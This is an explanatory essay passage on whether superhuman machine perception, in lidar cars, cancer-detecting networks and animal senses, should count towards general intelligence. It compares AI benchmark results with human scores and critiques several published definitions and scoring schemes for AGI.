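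The arithmetic goes wrong because the formula describes how scores vary together in a sample of people, and that depends on what makes people differ. One cause is genetic. *Genetic Pleiotropy Explains Associations between Musical Auditory Discrimination and Intelligence* compared identical and fraternal twins, who share different proportions of their genes, and attributed the link between the two abilities to genes that affect both. Health, sleep and motivation could also raise or lower someone's scores on a pitch test and a reasoning test taken on the same day. None of these causes applies to a pedestrian detector, and engineers can double the quality of its lidar without changing anything else about it.

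Among people, the correlation between sensory discrimination and intelligence mostly reflects how the brain processes a signal. Someone who goes blind loses all visual discrimination but does not become less intelligent. So the human studies have no counterpart to the part of a machine's lead that comes from better sensors.

### Bats, mantis shrimps and pigeons

Bats locate insects in the dark by emitting calls and timing the echoes, much as a lidar times its pulses. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air, so moving an object one centimetre further away delays its echo by 58 microseconds. In experiments in the 1970s, James Simmons found that bats could tell which of two targets was closer when the distances differed by a centimetre or two. No person could do this by ear, though some blind people learn to locate large objects by clicking their tongues.

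Evolution can produce a superb perceptual system for one way of life without producing anything like a human level of general ability. Bats, for example, use sonar to catch insects at night. They learn and remember well, but few biologists would rank them above chimpanzees in intelligence, whose senses are much like ours.

Perception can't be judged by the sensor alone. Mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor, while people have three. In 2014, Hanne Thoen and colleagues trained mantis shrimps to expect food at a light of a particular colour, then offered them a choice between that colour and another. The shrimps stopped choosing reliably when the two wavelengths were within roughly 12 to 25 nanometres of each other. People can often distinguish colours 1 to 4 nanometres apart.

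Thoen and colleagues suggested that the mantis shrimp recognises a colour from the pattern of receptors that respond, rather than by finely comparing their signals as our visual system does. This would be fast and take little processing. Compared with an ideal observer, the shrimp makes inefficient use of rich measurements. It still has a sensor advantage over us, because its eyes detect ultraviolet light and ours do not.

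Pigeons show that good extraction doesn't require much general ability either. In 2015, Richard Levenson and colleagues rewarded pigeons with food for correctly classifying images of breast tissue as benign or cancerous. In about two weeks the birds went from guessing to about 85% correct, and they did nearly as well on new images. When the team pooled four birds' choices, the AUC was 0.99.

The birds were less successful with breast X-rays. They learned to detect microcalcifications, including in new images. With suspicious masses, they apparently memorised the training images, because they could not classify new ones. The study showed that an animal can learn a difficult visual distinction from a few weeks of rewards, as the medical networks did from labels. It did not show that a pigeon could replace a pathologist, who has to examine whole slides and decide what a finding means for the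 patient.

### A general factor in language models

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The models' scores seem even more closely correlated than people's. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the average correlation between tests at 0.73 in the 2023 study and 0.56 in an earlier study of 29 models that found several factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Every benchmark loaded on that factor above 0.76, which implies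 correlations of at least 0.76² ≈ 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

Not every pair of tests is so closely linked. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor and positive correlations between all five of its tests, based on 19 models with complete scores. But the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, was only 0.04.

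The general factor could largely reflect how big and how recent a model is. A company that spends more on computing power and data usually gets a model that is better at mathematics, law and programming, and newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. The factor also depends on which models are tested. These studies include only language models, which companies design to do many things. If the sample also contained chess programs, calculators and REDMOD, the network that detects early pancreatic cancer, each of them would excel at one test and fail the rest, and the general factor would shrink.

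Most of this evidence does not cover perception. The benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* are text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The 2023 study does not call its factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because such intelligence should also show up on tests of spatial ability.

A small comparison of newer models does not clearly show whether visual tests load on the same factor. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on picture and video questions that people find easy. Six of those models also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results for OpenAI's own systems and its rivals'.

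| Model | Humanity's Sixth Sense | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 61.2 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 58.7 | 95.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 65.7 | 93.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.5% | 62.1 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 63.1 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 60.9 | 94.6% |

The general index combines many benchmarks, and its correlation with the visual scores is −0.13. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation is 0.67. With only six models, neither correlation is reliable. All six models are also strong, and correlations usually shrink when a sample covers a narrow range of ability. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra score almost the same on the general index but 24 percentage points apart on the visual test, so a model's general score can be a poor guide to how well it interprets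 a scene.

Video models give more direct evidence against a shared factor. According to The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling*, models that did well on knowledge tasks also tended to do well on spatial tasks but were weaker in perception. Abstraction did not correlate positively with any other ability. In Spearman's model, tests that load positively on a shared factor should all correlate positively with each other, apart from chance.

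### Visual tests that people find easy

In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* reported that leading models often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Those models are long out of date, but the question the paper raised is still useful, because a system that reasons well but cannot follow a line would show that general ability can exist without sharp perception.

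*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that rely as little as possible on language or knowledge, such as following a tangled line to its end, finding a matching shape or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also answered 20 of the questions. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points worse than the six-year-olds, and most of the other leading models did worse than the three-year-olds. *KidVis* (January 2026) also found that 20 models did much worse than children of six and seven on elementary visual tasks.

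Chen and colleagues think the models failed because they turned shapes into words too early. A person can check directly whether a puzzle piece fits a gap. A model might describe the piece as having "a shoulder" on the right, which loses the exact contour. When two lines crossed, models often continued along the wrong one. The best model scored 20.5% on counting blocks, some hidden behind others, while the adults got every one right.

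That gap has nearly closed for models that can run code. The Hugging Face model card *Kimi K3*, for a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a BabyVision score of 85.7% with the programming language Python and a top score of 90.5% among rival models. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare pixels or write a program that traces a line. The people tested had no such help. The models are also newer than those in the January test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the code. On ZeroBench, another very difficult visual test, code raised Kimi K3's score from 23% to 41%.

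Wherever code helped, the model had first failed to extract the answer from the picture, then succeeded by using a more general skill, programming, to make up for weak perception. General ability therefore improved perception, which reverses the link in the bus story, where an observer would infer general ability from sharp perception.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows a much larger gap. Its 522 questions ask what a scene implies, for example whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Guo and colleagues rejected any question that a close-up of the picture would answer. Twenty people averaged 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, but only 6.6% without the pictures, so it was clearly using them. In October 2026, Scale Labs ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%.

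| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, January 2026 | 94.1% | 49.7% |
| BabyVision with Python, later in 2026 | 94.1% (without Python) | 90.5% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, October 2026 | 93.1% | 55.4% |

The human score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only the questions on which every reviewer agreed, 522 out of 3,466. Funke and colleagues found a similar flaw in the experiment with cropped photographs, where people's answers had determined which images went into the test. If a test included only questions that six language models all found easy, people might score just as badly. So the gap shows that models lack some abilities almost everyone has, but it does not measure whose vision is better overall.

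Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to mistakes in perception, such as misjudging an object's size or which way it was facing. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture did not show directly, and only 5% from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right. On questions about hidden things, the type closest to the bus incident, GPT-6 Astra scored 60%.

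Tools helped less here than they did on BabyVision. On a subset of 388 questions, Astra reached 59.3% when it could run programs and inspect the images repeatedly. Across four combinations of model and software, cases where a model missed a decisive cue fell from 154 to 110, but cases where it mistook objects overlapping in the picture for objects lined up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture does not reveal how far away things are. People cannot measure the distances in a photograph either, but they have spent their lives moving among objects and know what such scenes are usually like.

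The same model can do very well on other visual tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and icons on a crowded computer screen, and that it transcribed printed string quartets much better than the previous model. It also solved 97.6% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which has 161 questions about scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 64% correctly in all three attempts, and Astra was two questions behind. There is no human score for comparison, but many of us would find a string quartet or a scientific image harder to read than a street scene. "Vision" covers many skills, and models acquire them in a different order than we do.

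### Each without the other

Neuropsychologists have a strong test for whether two abilities are separate. If one patient can recognise faces but not read, and another can read but not recognise faces, the two skills probably depend on at least partly different mechanisms. Psychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation. The first patient alone would be less convincing, because reading might simply be the harder task.

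AI now provides something similar for perception and general ability. REDMOD and the retinal networks extract information from images better than doctors can, but they do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra can prove new theorems and learn unfamiliar games, but it gets nearly half of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* wrong. This contrast is weaker than it was in January 2026, since models with code have almost caught up with adults on BabyVision, and it could disappear if models keep improving. The specialised systems would still have superhuman perception without general ability, as Fodor's theory would allow, which is why they are the cases that matter for interpreting the bus incident.

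High scores on tests of both perception and general ability would not settle how the two are connected either. If a general model sent a CT scan to REDMOD and then explained the result to the patient, the combination would detect early cancer better than a radiologist and discuss treatment sensibly. It would have both abilities because engineers had connected a specialised module to a general system, even though it would look like a single mind.

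## How definitions of general intelligence score abilities people lack

Scoring that combination for general intelligence requires deciding how much credit it deserves for detecting cancers that radiologists miss, and whether a better scanner should raise the score. Several published definitions of general intelligence are detailed enough to give an answer, but their answers differ, largely because only some of them use people as the standard.

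### A formula that covers any sensor

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog or a chatbot, whatever senses it had. They reviewed dozens of earlier definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

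Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π).

Here π is the agent, anything that chooses actions, and μ is an environment. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

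K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well in simple environments, which count most.

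In this framework, the agent is only the rule that turns everything it has received so far into its next action. Whatever determines what it receives belongs to the environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, states explicitly that an environment includes the way the agent perceives it. A sensor is therefore part of the environment.

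Suppose a driving program would earn a V of 0.6 on a dark street with only a camera, and 0.9 on the same street with a lidar. Formally, these are two different environments, and the sum that gives the program's Υ already includes both. Adding a lidar to the car therefore improves its driving but doesn't change the program's Υ.

An agent does earn credit for using a sensor well. A program that extracts more information from faint lidar returns has a higher V in every environment that supplies such returns. An agent also earns credit for moving its sensor to a better position, because moving is an action. The rats with infrared detectors did this when they swept their heads from side to side.

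But a single specialised skill adds very little to Υ. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, which has a very high V at chess and a low V almost everywhere else. They argue that a far simpler program would have a higher Υ. The program keeps a table of which rewards followed each action after each observation, picks the most promising action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It would lose every game of chess but learn simple regularities in a huge number of other environments. By the same reasoning, it would outscore a network that detected hidden pedestrians perfectly and did nothing else.

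The boundary between sensor and agent is less clear in a real car than in the formula. If a lidar filters out noise before passing on its data, an assessor could count the filter as part of the sensor or the agent. The choice changes which system Υ describes but not how the car drives.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly capable agents, but had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but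 rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters a great deal in practice. If a busy street takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a 20-bit environment, its weight is about 10³⁰¹ times smaller.

Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score well on Υ. Much of the human brain is specialised for input from human sense organs, so they thought some learning algorithms might score higher. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set of environments too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more useful to us, but the abilities it counts would then depend on human interests.

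### Levels of performance and breadth

Legg also co-wrote two later frameworks that do compare AI systems with people. One of them, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts AI systems into "Levels of AGI". Its grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

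| Level | Performance compared with people | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
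| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so one exceptional ability cannot raise its rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed the best language models at the lowest general level, Emerging AGI, even though the models were competent at writing short essays and simple code. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues described current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough."

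Superhuman perception therefore belongs in the cell called Superhuman Narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than any scientist. REDMOD would belong there too if it proved better than every radiologist at finding early pancreatic cancer. Morris and colleagues expect that even a car that could drive itself anywhere would be narrow, at Level 4 or 5. Chollet used the same imaginary car as an example of broad generalisation, so what counts as "narrow" depends heavily on whose scale is used.

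Morris and colleagues reason that a system that can do a task no human can do outperforms all humans by definition. Their examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. They mention these skills when they describe artificial superintelligence, the general system at Level 5, which might have them in addition to everything people can do. They do not suggest that one such skill would make a narrow system less narrow.

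Counting abilities that people lack as superhuman "by definition" makes Level 5 too easy to reach. The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, and no adult can detect infrared pulses. Any working lidar therefore outperforms all of them, and a smoke detector is superhuman in the same way. The grid excludes such devices only because it reserves its bottom row for things that are not AI, including calculators, despite their superhuman arithmetic. Placing a calculator there requires an assessor to consider how it works, but Morris and colleagues say that definitions should focus on capabilities rather than processes.

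They also ask which tools people should have when they are compared with AI. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the most informative comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. These aids would give the driver some sensor advantages too, so it would be harder for a robotaxi to count as superhuman.

Critics have objected to the two columns. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces them with five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system's level depends on how many tasks it has mastered and how varied they are. These levels would at least distinguish a car that drives in one city from one that drives in twenty. Detecting the hidden pedestrian would not make either car more general, since detecting pedestrians is part of driving.

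### The abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, taken from a theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

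The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, and they also limit how much perception can add to the total score. A system with vision ten times better than ours gets 10 points for it, the same as a system with flawless vision. Without this limit, exceptional vision could make up for almost any weakness. A system that scored 1,000% on vision and 5% on everything else would average 104.5%, which is above the score for an AGI.

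Specialised systems would not even get the full 10 points for visual processing, which here includes recognising everyday objects, describing short videos, generating images and solving spatial puzzles. REDMOD can do none of these. Its ability to find cancer in a normal-looking pancreas would add nothing to its score, because educated adults do not have that ability and the tests do not measure it.

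Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is close to Legg and Hutter's boundary, and it means that a car gets no credit for having a lidar. But a model with no audio input still gets zero for auditory processing, however well it reasons, so a system can lose 10 points for lacking a human sense but can't gain any for having a sense that people lack.

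Legg and Hutter had already criticised the use of human intelligence tests on machines. We can assume that a person who does well on such a test is more than a collection of procedures for answering its typical questions, but a computer program might be only that. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by describing the abilities to test and letting assessors choose the best available questions, instead of publishing a fixed set that developers could train on.

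### A profile instead of a total

The other framework Legg helped write is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also divides cognition into ten parts, called faculties, but does not add up their scores. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

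To build a system's cognitive profile, testers would give it and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. If it beat 900 out of 1,000 people on perception and 200 on social cognition, its scores would be 90% and 20%. Burnell and colleagues treat any faculty below the median as a significant weakness, and a system would have to be above the median on all ten faculties to match at least half of the sample on each.

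They admit that some AI abilities do not fit their framework, such as "LiDAR perception and native image generation", and say future versions will need to identify, characterise and incorporate them. Scoring an AI by the percentage of people it outperforms is not enough to do this, because the score cannot rise above 100%. A lidar with a range of 50 metres and one with a range of 500 would score the same if both outperformed everyone in the sample. Legg and Hutter had noted the same problem with IQ, which only shows how a person compares with other people, and wanted an absolute measure for machines.

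Language models have a sense that people lack, because they receive text directly as data, while people have to see it, hear it or feel it in braille. Burnell and colleagues dealt with this difference by deciding that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. The equivalent for a car would be to test whether it can locate a pedestrian, whichever sensors it uses.

The car's score also depends on what people are given during the test. Burnell and colleagues want to assess a whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the people in the comparison the same tools that the AI is expected to use. If a lidar counts as part of the car, people would have to search a pitch-black street with their own eyes, and the car would beat nearly all of them. If it counts as a tool, people would get the lidar picture too, and many of them would do as well as the car.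 The car's score could drop from nearly 100% to around the median without any change to the car. Burnell and colleagues recognise the general difficulty, which they compare to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

They also note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. This is more lenient than a fixed 10-point penalty for a missing sense. But they don't specify how to combine scores for sight, hearing and text into one perception score, so the effect of a missing sense on that score would depend on the testers' method.

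### What an average hides

A single total is easier to quote than a profile, but the method of averaging can matter as much as the test results. Suppose a system scores 100% on one ability and 5% on the other nine. Its arithmetic mean is

(100 + 9 × 5)/10 = 14.5%.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100 × 5⁹)^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

Ten scores of 14.5% would have the same arithmetic mean as this system's scores but a geometric mean more than twice as high, because for a given arithmetic mean, the geometric mean is highest when all the scores are equal.

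Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a measure of general intelligence should do this. The arithmetic mean lets great strength in one ability compensate for the near absence of another. Fourati thinks real minds and machines seldom work that way, because reasoning depends on working memory, learning depends on long-term memory, and the weakest part often limits the whole. The proposed measure uses a family of averages:

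M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p),

where s stands for each of the scores in turn. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) for all values of p between −1 and 1.

| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's score |
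|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on all ten | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% on one, 5% on nine | 14.5% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 14.5% on all ten | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Perfecting a single ability adds 9.5 points to the arithmetic mean but less than 3 to Fourati's score. The lower figure seems to better describe the general ability of a system that is superhuman at one kind of perception and poor at everything else. GPT-5 scores 24% on Fourati's measure, compared with the 58% Fourati uses for its arithmetic mean, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

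The stricter averages also have problems. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. With Hendrycks's scores for GPT-5, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while a floor of 1% gives about 39%, even though no test could distinguish between abilities at those two floors. Fourati concedes that the strictest averages are too harsh on uneven systems, so the final score covers a range of p, but the limits of that range are also a matter of judgement.

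The measure also gives the wrong result for some people. A blind person who got zero for visual processing and full marks on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, a geometric mean of about 25%, and a score of about 38% on Fourati's measure. Yet nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The argument about the weakest part holds for tasks that need every ability at once, but many tasks need only a few, and people and machines can often find another way to do the rest. For example, a model that cannot form long-term memories can keep notes.

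Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

### Strange intelligence

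All of these scores except Υ depend on a list of things that people can do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) consider such a standard human-centred. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail at once in the deep sea. We would also do poorly if judged by a dolphin's everyday tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if we define general intelligence by what people happen to do well, we treat one species' strengths and weaknesses as a universal standard.

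They call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it differs. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that almost no person would make, sometimes within the same kind of task. Their examples include networks' mistakes on adversarial images, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to features people cannot see. They add that we have blind spots too, and that nobody takes our susceptibility to optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence.

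Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AI systems that far exceed people at some things and fall well short of them at others. Schneider applies the term to chatbots, and it fits GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at mathematics than at interpreting everyday scenes. Schneider warns that we may be caught off guard if we don't expect AI to surpass us until it becomes humanlike. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the idea but note that many autistic people object to the word "savant", which comes from an offensive label and has encouraged a stereotype.

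Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject any single scale of intelligence. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they think there are too many possible goals and environments to weigh against one another without arbitrary choices. For any formula that scores a system, another that is about as plausible would give a very different score. Υ doesn't favour human senses, but it is open to the same criticism because its weights depend on the choice of programming language and on accepting Occam's razor.

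The same paper gives good reasons not to use this argument to credit a robotaxi with general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that self-driving cars and chess programs are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with the board in clear view of its cameras. They also conclude that excellent performance on one kind of task does not justify any assumption about a system's abilities on other kinds. This applies to detecting a hidden pedestrian just as it does to an IQ test. Similarly, a single bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

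It may seem inconsistent to reject every scale and still call the car narrow, but some comparisons come out the same on nearly all reasonable scales. Take the system that scores 100% on one ability and 5% on nine, and compare it with a person who scores 50% on all ten. If the strong ability has weight w and the other nine share the rest, the system scores higher only if

100w + 5(1 − w) > 50,

which means that w must be more than 0.47. An assessor would have to give a single ability almost half of the total weight to rank the system above the person. One can doubt that there is a correct set of weights and still be confident that this one is unreasonable. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with a mathematician who drives to work is much harder, because each is far better than the other at many things and modest changes in the weights could reverse the order.

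The objection that a score is human-centred also matters more for some uses than for others. Morris and colleagues want tests to reflect tasks that people value. A list of human abilities is a sensible starting point for judging whether a system could do an office job, since lidar is irrelevant to most of those jobs. But the list is a poor guide to abilities a machine might have that nobody has thought to test, and an assessor who relied on it alone could miss a dangerous one.

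### Reporting a perceptual feat

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and finds that the claim holds only under a definition based on task performance. The paper also notes that phrases such as "better than the average human" leave at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

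For any perceptual feat, an assessor should state those choices and report two comparisons between the machine and people. In the first, people use their own senses. In the second, they get the machine's data in a form they have practised reading. The difference between the two results shows how much of the machine's lead came from the sensor. The assessor should also report the software's efficiency where testers can measure it.

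A result for an ability that people lack should appear in a separate list beside the system's cognitive profile and should not count towards any total. It needs absolute measures, such as the distance at which the system detects a pedestrian and how often it reports one who isn't there, because a percentile cannot distinguish two systems that both beat everyone. The profile should leave a blank where the system has no input of the required kind, and show a zero only where it received the input and failed. The report should also specify whether the testers assessed one network or the whole car, and how much new data and engineering the system needed before it could do anything similar elsewhere.

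For the pedestrian behind the bus, most of the entries would be empty.

| What to report | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect a pedestrian on the far side of a stopped bus |
| System assessed | A whole car with cameras, radar and lidar |
| People with their own senses | No test, though the driver's seat had no view of the pedestrian |
| People with the car's data | No test; Dolgov could not at first interpret the log |
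| Hit rate and false alarm rate | Not published |
| Same ability with other objects or sensors | Not published |
| Independent check | None |

Waymo could calculate the hit and false alarm rates from recordings it already has, and a few dozen trained volunteers would probably be enough for the comparison with people.
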